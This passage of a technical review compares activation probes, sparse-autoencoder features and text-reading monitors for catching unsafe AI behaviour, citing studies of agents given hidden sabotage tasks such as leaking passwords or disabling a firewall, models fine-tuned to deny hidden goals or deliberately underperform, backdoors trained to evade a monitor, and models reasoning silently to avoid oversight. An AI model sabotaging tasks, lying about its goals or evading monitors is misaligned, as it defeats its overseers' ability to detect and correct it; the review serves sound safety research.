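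The main ablation looks sounder, since the 12 models' scores do average to the stated means. The paper says in some places that the concatenated version uses the same four layers as DRIFT, and in another that it uses only three of them. If it used three, it matched DRIFT with less information. Still, someone should rerun the released code before relying on the exact scores.

### Robots that fail partway through

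The best evidence for tracking change comes from robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The monitor reads one activation per time step and scores how likely the run is to fail.

The training data show only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and then miss the bowl, so labelling every step of that run a failure would mislabel many good steps. Park and colleagues instead compare the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one, using the loss

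max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

The loss is zero once the failed run's peak is higher by at least the margin m. A second term pushes a failed run's average score to be higher after its sharpest rise than before it.

They trained four kinds of network this way, on two robot models in a simulator. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over tasks that appeared in training and tasks that did not.

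| Network | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (current step only) | 0.765 | 0.743 |
| Transformer | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| GRU | 0.834 | 0.893 |
| LSTM | 0.843 | 0.888 |

The GRU, LSTM and transformer can all use information from earlier steps, and all three clearly beat the MLP. Park and colleagues suspect that the two recurrent networks, the GRU and LSTM, did better than the transformer because there was little training data.

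However, the size of the gain depends on the training method. Park and colleagues also tested SAFE, an earlier method that does label every step of a failed run as a failure. With SAFE, the MLP beat the LSTM in nine out of ten comparisons. SAFE's MLP, trained with more weight on later steps, averaged about 0.80 on OpenVLA and 0.84 on π0. The new LSTM therefore leads the best MLP by about 0.04 on OpenVLA and 0.05 on π0, rather than by the 0.08 and 0.15 implied by the table. A running average of the MLP's scores would be another useful baseline, because the recurrent networks may partly be smoothing out noise.

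### Why memory may help more with robots

One likely reason is that the robot models in this setup have no memory. At each step, the model receives the current images, the instruction and the robot's position, but nothing about earlier steps. When a robot reaches for a cup for the fifth time, its model may produce almost the same activation as it did the first time. A monitor with memory can detect the repetition.

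A language model can use everything it has already written, so the activation at the end of an answer can reflect the steps that led to it. A recurrent monitor then has less to add. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it's right, recurrent monitors should help less with robot models that do have a memory.

The two studies also measure different kinds of change. DRIFT averages over the tokens before it compares layers, so PARALLAX's ablation doesn't test monitors that track an answer token by token. EigenTrack and HD-NDEs might still pass a similar test. A robot monitor also has to raise an alarm during the run, while DRIFT analyzes a finished answer.

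Language-model agents are somewhere in between. They work over many steps, like robots, but they usually have a record of what they have done. A recurrent monitor seems worth trying on long agent runs, especially if the agent's earlier steps no longer fit in its context.

Hallucination and robot failure only partly resemble deliberate misbehavior. Hallucination often occurs when a model lacks the right answer, whereas a lying model has it, and a robot dropping a dish involves no concealment. Backdoors are closer because the model has learned to misbehave when a trigger appears. But in Min and colleagues' tests, the misbehavior was insulting the user or refusing a harmless request, and the attacker, rather than the model, had planned it.

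Training can also remove the signal. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep the velocity monitor's score low, the share of attacks it missed rose from zero to 76.5% for one type of trigger, 16.5% for a second and 4% for a third. The version that read only one layer missed at least 90% of attacks with each type. Reading many layers made the monitor harder to evade, but this experiment doesn't show whether measuring change also helped.

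A developer with labelled examples should start with concatenated layers and try a recurrent monitor only when the task unfolds over many steps. An easy way to check a recurrent monitor is to shuffle the steps and retrain it. If it scores just as well on shuffled steps, it isn't using their order, and a simpler pooling rule will probably work as well.

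## Decide whether to use sparse features

A monitor can convert a model's activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before checking them for unsafe behavior. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as contagious diseases or requests for instructions. Monitors that use these features have rarely detected unsafe behavior better than a good probe on the original activations. The features are more useful for finding out what a probe has learned.

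### From an activation to a few features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature values z, and a decoder, which uses z to build an approximation ĥ of the original. In a common design, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use, these are

z = TopK(ReLU(W(h − m) + b))

ĥ = m + Dz

Here m is roughly the average activation. Each row of W measures how strongly one feature is present, and TopK keeps only the largest values, often 64 of them. Each column of D is the direction that a feature adds to the activation. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ close to h, without using labels.

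The developer then trains a logistic regression probe, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did, on the k features whose averages differ most between unsafe and safe examples. A feature that averages 2.0 on unsafe examples and 0.3 on safe ones ranks above one that averages 5.0 and 4.8, because its averages differ by 1.7 rather than 0.2.

Training the SAE takes the most compute. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs, which has about 512,000 features, on 144 billion tokens. Running an SAE also takes more compute than running a linear probe. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while encoding 16,384 features needs about 59 million. A probe that uses 128 features would need only about 459,000 if it could skip the others, but TopK needs the values of all the features to find the largest ones. Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with a fixed threshold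 after training, which lets a monitor compute each feature separately.

### Reasons for and against

A probe on 16 features has 17 parameters to fit, while a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, has 3,585 on Gemma 2 9B. The smaller probe is less able to memorize a small training set or fit wrong labels. If a feature does represent harmful intent, a probe that relies on it should also keep working when the wording changes. A developer can also read descriptions of the 16 features, but can't interpret a dense probe's 3,584 weights by reading them.

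The argument against using sparse features is that the features z can't contain information that the original activations h lack, and the encoder loses some. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) trained probes on the reconstructed activations ĥ instead of h, the probes generally did slightly worse.

The features may also fail to match the concept the developer cares about. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two ways this happens. An SAE can split a concept across several features, or a specialized feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, the feature for chemical weapons might stay inactive on prompts about nerve agents because a separate feature for nerve agents activates instead.

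New combinations of familiar concepts are hard for both kinds of probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers models that represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions. Different combinations of concepts can then produce the same activation, and no linear rule can separate them. SAEs also failed to recover the concepts, but a method that searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input succeeded. This result supports trying better encoders, which monitor developers have hardly done.

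### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including identifying hate speech, spam, and headlines that had appeared on the front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated most of them on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly released SAEs for both. All the probes read the last token. The SAE probes for Gemma used k = 16 for readability or k = 128 for accuracy.

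In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether SAE probes improve a developer's toolbox. They started with five ordinary methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and an MLP. They tried ten settings of each, picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on test data. Then they added the SAE probes and picked again. If SAE probes are useful, the second pick should do better on the test data.

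| Condition | What varied | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shift | Language, spelling or subject of the test examples | Often worse |

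With ample data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. That rose to as many as 40 tasks in the harder conditions, but the SAE probes often did no better than the other probes on test data.

The toolbox test is slightly unfair to SAE probes, because adding several at once makes it more likely that one is selected because of a lucky validation score. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary method, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

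For the last two conditions, they couldn't use the toolbox because they couldn't choose the best probe using noisy or unrepresentative validation data. They compared one SAE probe with logistic regression instead. One result on noise favored sparse features. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels seem to be wrong, judging by a majority vote of three language models. On the apparently mislabeled sentences, a single SAE feature was much more accurate than logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones.

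The shift condition covers only eight tasks, but one of them, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a sparse probe can fail. One feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. The feature responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so it represented something narrower than its description, which mentioned living rooms and parlors.

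### New jailbreaks

Few of those 113 tasks involve safety, but DeepMind's team got a similar result on harmful requests. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts came with one of four jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocuous, such as a count of its words. The test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks, and new innocuous instructions, such as finding synonyms for the words in the request.

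With five or more features, the sparse probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones, where the dense probe was still close to perfect. Training the SAE further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. The team had expected the dense probe to do better on familiar prompts and the sparse probe to do better on new ones.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this result is weak evidence about SAEs, because even if an SAE broke activations into exactly the right concepts, a probe on a few of them might not generalize much better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the team replied that a result close to the dense probe's would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks's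 objection matters for judging SAEs as a research tool, but much less for choosing a monitor, because the sparse probe caught new jailbreaks less reliably whoever is right.

### Wins over weak baselines

Some studies found an advantage for sparse features, usually when the SAE probe used the whole text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers at Anthropic to detect prompts about bioweapons. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on activations. The activation classifier did slightly better on a dataset of human prompts. The SAE also had an advantage because they had trained it on a mix that was 90% biology text.

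Taking the maximum over tokens suits features much better than activations. A feature's maximum shows whether a concept appears anywhere in the text, but a single number in an activation has no such meaning. If two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), taking the maximum of each number gives (3, 4), which resembles neither. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes improved with the maximum, but their activation probes did not, so using it for both favors the SAE.

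Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters. When every probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could take the maximum over the whole text but dense probes still read only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6%. When dense attention probes were also allowed, the figure fell to 8.7%. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the whole effect comes from a handful of datasets.

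Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels also reversed the project's original conclusion after trying stronger baselines. They had first written up their results in a blog post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" and later changed the title.

Tillman and Mossing's results for GPT-4o are more favorable to SAE probes. With enough training data, their SAE probes beat last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. But the SAE probes used the whole text, and the study didn't test an attention probe. In two of four tests on a new language or format, the SAE probes generalized worse than last-token probes. Probes that use an appended question were about as accurate as the SAE probes with ample data and more accurate when labels were scarce, and the SAE probes added little to them.

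Lamsiyah and colleagues examine why published results on classification with SAE features disagree. They note that one study favoring SAE features, on Gemma models, compared them only with last-token activations. But they don't think this pooling choice explains all of the disagreement, since the studies also differ in their models, feature selection and classifiers. They recommend an experiment that holds the model, layer, labels and tuning effort fixed and varies one choice at a time, but nobody seems to have run it. Until someone does, the safest reading is that much of the reported advantage of SAE features comes from weak baselines, though a small advantage may remain on some tasks.

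Sparsity can help without an SAE. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trained probes on 900 prompts to predict whether a model needs to use a tool. A probe on 151 inputs selected from the model's neurons had an AUROC of 0.934, while a dense probe on 94,720 inputs had 0.880. The dense probe scored 0.9998 on its training data, so it clearly overfit. The two probes used inputs from different parts of the model, so sparsity may not account for the whole gap, and a stronger penalty might have helped the dense probe. Still, when labels are this scarce, selecting neurons takes much less compute than training an SAE.

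### Massive activations

SAE probes may do badly because the SAEs themselves are flawed. Delisle and Tan describe one serious flaw. In many models, a few activation values become enormous on certain tokens, often the first. As a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

An SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and neglecting the rest. Suppose the direction accounts for 99% of the variation, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of everything else. By the standard measure, only 0.33% of the variation is unexplained. For Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

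Delisle and Tan's fix is to remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model, but barely changed probe accuracy. They tested probes on four text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, and averaged each feature over the first 64 tokens. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent.

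| Model | 20 features | 20 features, fixed SAE | 100 features | 100 features, fixed SAE | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

The dense probe did better on every model. These SAEs were small, with four features for every number in the activation, and were trained on only five million tokens, so the gap might be narrower with larger ones. Massive activations probably don't explain Kantamneni and colleagues' results, because Delisle and Tan found that the standard measure understated error by only about 2% to 5% in the two families of released SAEs used in that study.

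### Using features to inspect a probe

Sparse features can still help a developer who deploys a dense probe. Looking at which features separate the unsafe training examples from the safe ones can expose shortcuts in the data, as it did for Bricken and colleagues and for DeepMind's team. The SAE can come from a different model than the monitored one, because it is only being used to examine the data. DeepMind's team cleaned their data this way before training any of the probes they compared, so the SAE may have contributed to the dense probe's strong results.

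Other methods can find flaws in a dataset with less work than an SAE requires. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, looked at where it scored highest, and found the same flaw in one dataset that an SAE feature had revealed.

Feature descriptions, which language models usually write, can also be misleading. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability is to have people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test, but had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature improved AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but didn't help on a third. On the living-room task,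 the feature that o1 ranked last, described as relating to laboratory equipment, did best of the eight on the French text.

Massive activations are a bigger problem here than for detection. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. With their fix, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the affected models. A probe's features may be more stable because they come from a different ranking. Even so, a developer should check that an explanation still holds after retraining the SAE before relying on it.

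Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned dense probe when the target is known, and using an SAE when many different questions can share the same features. A developer who already has an SAE for a model can add its features to the candidates with little extra work and use validation data to choose among them. Training an SAE for a single monitor is hard to justify, and the money would probably be better spent on labelled examples.

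## Compare with monitors that read only text

A probe can detect unsafe behavior accurately and still be unnecessary, because a language model computes its activations from the text it processes. The probe may detect only what a careful reader of that text would notice. Whether the probe adds anything to a text monitor depends on how capable the monitor is, how much of the text it receives, and whether it has information about the model that wrote the text.

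### The information argument

Suppose a text monitor sees everything the model read and wrote. Call this text T. For a fixed model, the activations h are a function of it:

h = f(T)

A probe computes a score g(h), which equals g(f(T)), so the probe's score is a function of the text too. Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

Here Y is the correct label, safe or unsafe, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Computing something from T can lose information about Y but can't add any, so a text monitor with unlimited ability could always match the probe. This holds even if the model chooses its words randomly, because T includes the words it chose.

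Real text monitors have limited ability, though. The number 3,233 has only one pair of prime factors, 53 and 61, but a reader has to work them out unless they saw the multiplication. Similarly, a model may have worked out that a line of code opens a security hole. A probe might detect that conclusion in the activations, but a text monitor has to infer it from the text.

Text monitors also often have less context than the model. A developer may not give them the model's written reasoning or the system prompt, which contains the instructions that come before a conversation. The model's activations depend on this context, so a probe can use it indirectly.

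Finally, a text monitor may not have access to the model's weights. The function f differs between models, so the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, as with the two models in the introduction that denied the same hidden goal. Any text monitor has to give identical denials the same score, so if half of them are lies, its AUROC is 0.5 however capable it is.

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the conversation, so a good enough text monitor could catch it. Identifying an introspective falsehood requires information about the model that isn't in the transcript.

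### How much the original activations add

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested how much worse a monitor performs when it reads activations from a slightly altered transcript. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters were asked whether the author of a forum post was in the wrong, and the prompt included a hint from the user favoring one answer. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The transcript doesn't show this, because it can look the same whether the hint changed the model's answer or not.

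The monitor is a small set of extra weights attached to the model. These weights stay off while the model reads the post and answers. The developer then appends "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and switches the weights on, and the model outputs yes or no using everything it computed earlier. To check that this design can read internal information, Oldfield and colleagues trained a monitor to tell whether they had added a random vector to an activation or subtracted it. The monitor succeeded even though the text contained no clue.

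They then trained separate monitors on the original transcripts and on three altered versions. Each monitor had to predict what the model did in the original transcript. The table gives their AUROCs and those of two baselines that need no training.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words, packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
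| Same words, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, without extra weights | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations did best on every model, but they beat the strongest altered version by only 0.004 to 0.014. The smallest lead, on Gemma 4 12B, was within the margin of error.

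The answer margin did surprisingly well. It uses only the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers:

log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

A model that chose the hinted answer with probability 0.55 has a margin of −0.2, and a model that chose it with probability 0.99 has a margin of −4.6. The first model was nearly undecided, so it is more likely to have switched because of the hint.

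The margin between the two monitors was much less reliable on a second task, in which an agent reviewed a code change and a planted note told it to accept the change. On Qwen3-14B, the text-only monitor scored 0.56 and the monitor on original activations scored 0.94. On Gemma 4 12B, they scored 0.82 and 0.80, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

The original activations helped more when the model's behavior was sensitive to wording. In about one in six of Qwen3-14B's test examples, paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint made a difference. All the monitors did worse on these examples, but the original activations still had the highest average score on every model, often with a larger lead than usual. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these examples than on the rest. A developer who looked only at the overall scores might think the margin was nearly as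 good as a trained monitor.

The gap of only 0.014 suggests that a monitor rarely needs the activations from the original run. Replaying the exact tokens worked almost as well as using the live activations, as the information argument predicts. A company that stores conversations as text could therefore run them through the same model later and monitor those activations. The gap does not measure how much activations add to a text monitor, because every trained monitor benefited from the model's weights when the altered transcripts went through the same model. None of the comparisons used an outside language model that only reads the transcript.

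If a probe works nearly as well on a different model, its signal is probably mostly about the text, or about facts that any capable model knows, and a text monitor could use those too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each activation by its angles to a few hundred reference examples, so that models of different sizes have comparable coordinates. Probes moved to another model this way kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average. At 85%, a score of 0.90 would fall to about 0.84. Results varied by task. When probes predicted the correct answer to a two-choice question, scores fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on general exam questions, and from 0.891 to 0.725 on questions about common misconceptions.

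### Catching sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes directly with text monitors. They trained their probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), their collection of 163,016 transcripts. About three quarters come from existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply to this question can each be true or false, so a probe can't succeed just by checking whether the reply is "Yes" or "No". Another 18% come from models playing deception games, lying under pressure or continuing a conversation in which the assistant has behaved badly. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports what a tool returned.

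Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. A bigger weakness is that most of the transcripts are artificial and only 5.5% contain written reasoning, so tests on working agents differ substantially from the training data.

For SHADE-Arena, each agent ran on 14 scenarios, 25 times honestly and 25 times with a system prompt that assigned a hidden side task. For example, an agent settling a user's debts might slip in an extra bank transfer. Claude Haiku 5.5 then labelled every step from the start of the side task onward as unsafe, even if it was harmless by itself, and all other steps as safe. The text monitors read the user's task and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or system prompt.

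The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best of these text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used BashArena, which has 628 usable system-administration tasks and four side tasks, such as leaking passwords or disabling the firewall. The table compares the covariance probe with text monitors on the same BashArena steps, with recall measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

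| Agent | Text monitor | AUROC, text | AUROC, probe | Recall, text | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | The agent's own model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | The agent's own model | 0.866 | 0.972 | 0% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
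| Kimi K3 | The agent's own model | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

Two monitors whose AUROC differs by 0.004 can differ by 38 percentage points in recall. The covariance probe had higher AUROC and recall for every agent, and it cost far less to run.

However, some of the gap in recall comes from how the text monitors score steps. They use whole numbers from 0 to 100, and many safe steps get the maximum. Nemotron-3 Ultra scored 1.03% of the safe steps at 100, so any threshold that flagged steps would exceed a 1% false-positive rate, and its recall at that rate was zero. Its recall might have been much higher at a 2% rate. Averaging several scores for each step would break many of these ties.

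Refusals also worsened the text monitors' results. On SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the unsafe steps by Qwen3.5-397B, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter flagged the cybersecurity content. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as the highest suspicion score. But Opus also refused to score about 5% of the safe steps, so it could not reach a 1% false-positive rate. The experiment doesn't show how well Opus would have done with the filter off.

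The probes probably had an advantage in context as well. The agent's activations presumably reflect the system prompt that assigned the side task, which the text monitors couldn't see. Suppose a detector recognized only that prompt and gave every step of a sabotage run the same high score. On SHADE-Arena, 65% of Qwen3.5-397B's safe steps come from honest runs, and the other 35% come from sabotage runs before the side task begins. The detector would rank unsafe steps above the honest runs and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of

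0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83

The probes scored much higher, so they must also have tracked what the agent was doing. But knowing the side task makes it easier to recognize steps that serve it. A model that learned to sabotage during training would have no prompt describing the side task, so the probes' advantage over text monitors might be smaller.

A related problem is reward hacking, where a model cheats on a task's tests or scoring. *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to detect it. But cheating often leaves visible traces. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on coding agents, simple features of the code ranked runs about as well as an elaborate probe, and activations helped mainly at a low false-positive rate.

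### Which probe did best

The four kinds of probe had similar AUROCs on most of the larger agents, but their recall could differ greatly. These are the results on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probes | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Averaged MLPs | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Axial probe | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Covariance probe | 29.1% | 64.5% |
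| GPT-6.1 Sol, reading text | 0% | 65.1% |

The linear probes caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra and the least on Kimi K3. A developer who had tested only one of these agents would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. GPT-6.1 Sol also caught slightly more than any probe on Kimi K3, which contradicts the paper's claim that probes outperformed every text monitor that read only actions. (Its zero on Nemotron-3 Ultra comes from giving too many safe steps the maximum score.)

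Poor tuning may explain part of the simpler probes' trouble on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and reused them for every model. Other settings they tried on Kimi K3 would have raised the MLPs' AUROC on validation data from 0.917 to 0.946. The linear baseline could probably have been better too, because the linear probes trained best at the highest learning rate in the search. On Qwen3.5-397B, their loss fell from 0.442 at the second-highest rate to 0.339 at the highest.

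The amount of training data also affects the comparison. Increasing it from 39,000 transcripts to the full set of about 153,000 raised the AUROC of all four kinds of probe on all three of the largest agents. Most gains were 0.01 or less, and three of the twelve were too small to be statistically clear. The largest by far was 0.175, for the MLPs on Kimi K3. With less data, the axial and covariance probes' lead over the MLPs on that agent would have looked much larger.

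With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of sources from 14 to 28 had little effect, changing the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

Probes should have their clearest advantage on introspective falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three kinds.

The test used exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. The model then received a hint pointing to a different answer. If it switched and then claimed it would have given the same answer without the hint, the claim was a lie. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe scored close to 1.0, and so did the self-report score, the answer-probability baseline described earlier.

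In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and sometimes repeated the Chinese government's position instead of answering truthfully. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, so a text monitor can also do this task if it runs on a model without the same censorship. Probes would be most useful here to someone who only has access to censored models.

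The hidden-goal test is the hardest for text monitors. It uses eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a goal and deny having it. Researchers asked each version about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it didn't have, where a denial is honest. They removed the written reasoning and appended "Did you respond truthfully?". The median AUROC was 0.91 for both the axial probe and the self-report score, which required no training.

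The self-report score uses the model's own weights, which an outside reader lacks, so it isn't a text monitor. But it shows that outperforming a text monitor doesn't always require a probe.

Neither method would be reliable enough to show that a model has no hidden goal. At a 2% false-positive rate, the axial probe detected 40% of the lies on the median model and the self-report score detected 39%. The axial probe's AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight models, but it was 0.81 and 0.83 on two that secretly assume the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately gets maths questions wrong.

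Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it. Adding an example of the hidden behavior to the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93, which they take as support. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because any missed lie could then be put down to the model not believing it was lying. Researchers would need a way to check the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on the probe.

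A probe can also miss a model's goal if testers don't use a prompt that triggers it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers, but not free users, toward a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the system prompt identified a business customer, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about GPUs, and the probe caught 94% of its denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt identified a free user, the same model never recommended Bird Labs, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials.

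### Why two studies disagree about hidden goals

Seven of those eight models come from Cooney and colleagues, who reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviors, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and checked that each model's reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected behavior in new situations. For instance, a model trained to think the user is a woman should use feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. The gender models showed the trained belief in 60% of such cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6.

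Both probes fell to a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models. A third detector used patterns in the model's answer probabilities for 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that followed each response. Its median AUROC was 0.93 on models prompted to lie, but 0.62 on models trained to hide something.

The only detector that performed well was GPT-5.5 Pro, a text monitor that read each transcript, including the reasoning, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had discarded answers whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, so the reasoning it read was bound to contain evidence of that belief.

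The results disagree partly because the two papers emphasize different metrics. Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold they set using ordinary questions, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasize AUROC. But the AUROCs still differ, at 0.75 and 0.91.

The larger training set could explain the rest, since Cooney and colleagues trained their own probe on lies about which country a city is in, a much narrower set than FIBS. But it can't explain why the self-report score, which needs no training, also reached 0.91.

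The choice of test cases probably matters too. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor reading the reasoning flagged and the honest denials that it did not flag. This removes mislabelled answers but may also remove difficult ones. They also used only the versions based on Qwen 3.6, in which the gender beliefs were better established. They compared the scores for "Yes" and "No" replies, as described in the introduction.

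The detectors in Cooney and colleagues' study also failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave a model the gender instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it, their own probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened that probe on the trained models. The probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe did little better than chance even with the prompt, so it probably wasn't suited to this kind of lie.

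### Monitors that answer in words

Some newer monitors translate activations into language. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them, such as whether the other model has a hidden goal. A developer can ask a new question without training a new probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues included a text-only monitor in their hidden-goal test. Its median AUROC was 0.94, slightly above the 0.91 that the axial probe and the self-report score each achieved, and it caught 43% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. This is promising, but eight models are too few to establish such a small advantage.

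Text baselines are especially important for these monitors because a fluent guess can sound informed. Oldfield and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2026), in which text-only methods did as well at recalling facts as methods that put activations into words. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that access to activations didn't improve predictions of a model's behavior, and Bauer and colleagues (2026), who describe problems with hallucination. A simple check is to give a language model the same question and transcript without the activations. If its answers are equally accurate, the activations aren't helping.

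### When models write down less

Text monitors do best when they can read a model's reasoning, and that reasoning may be getting less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

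One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down to solve a problem. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

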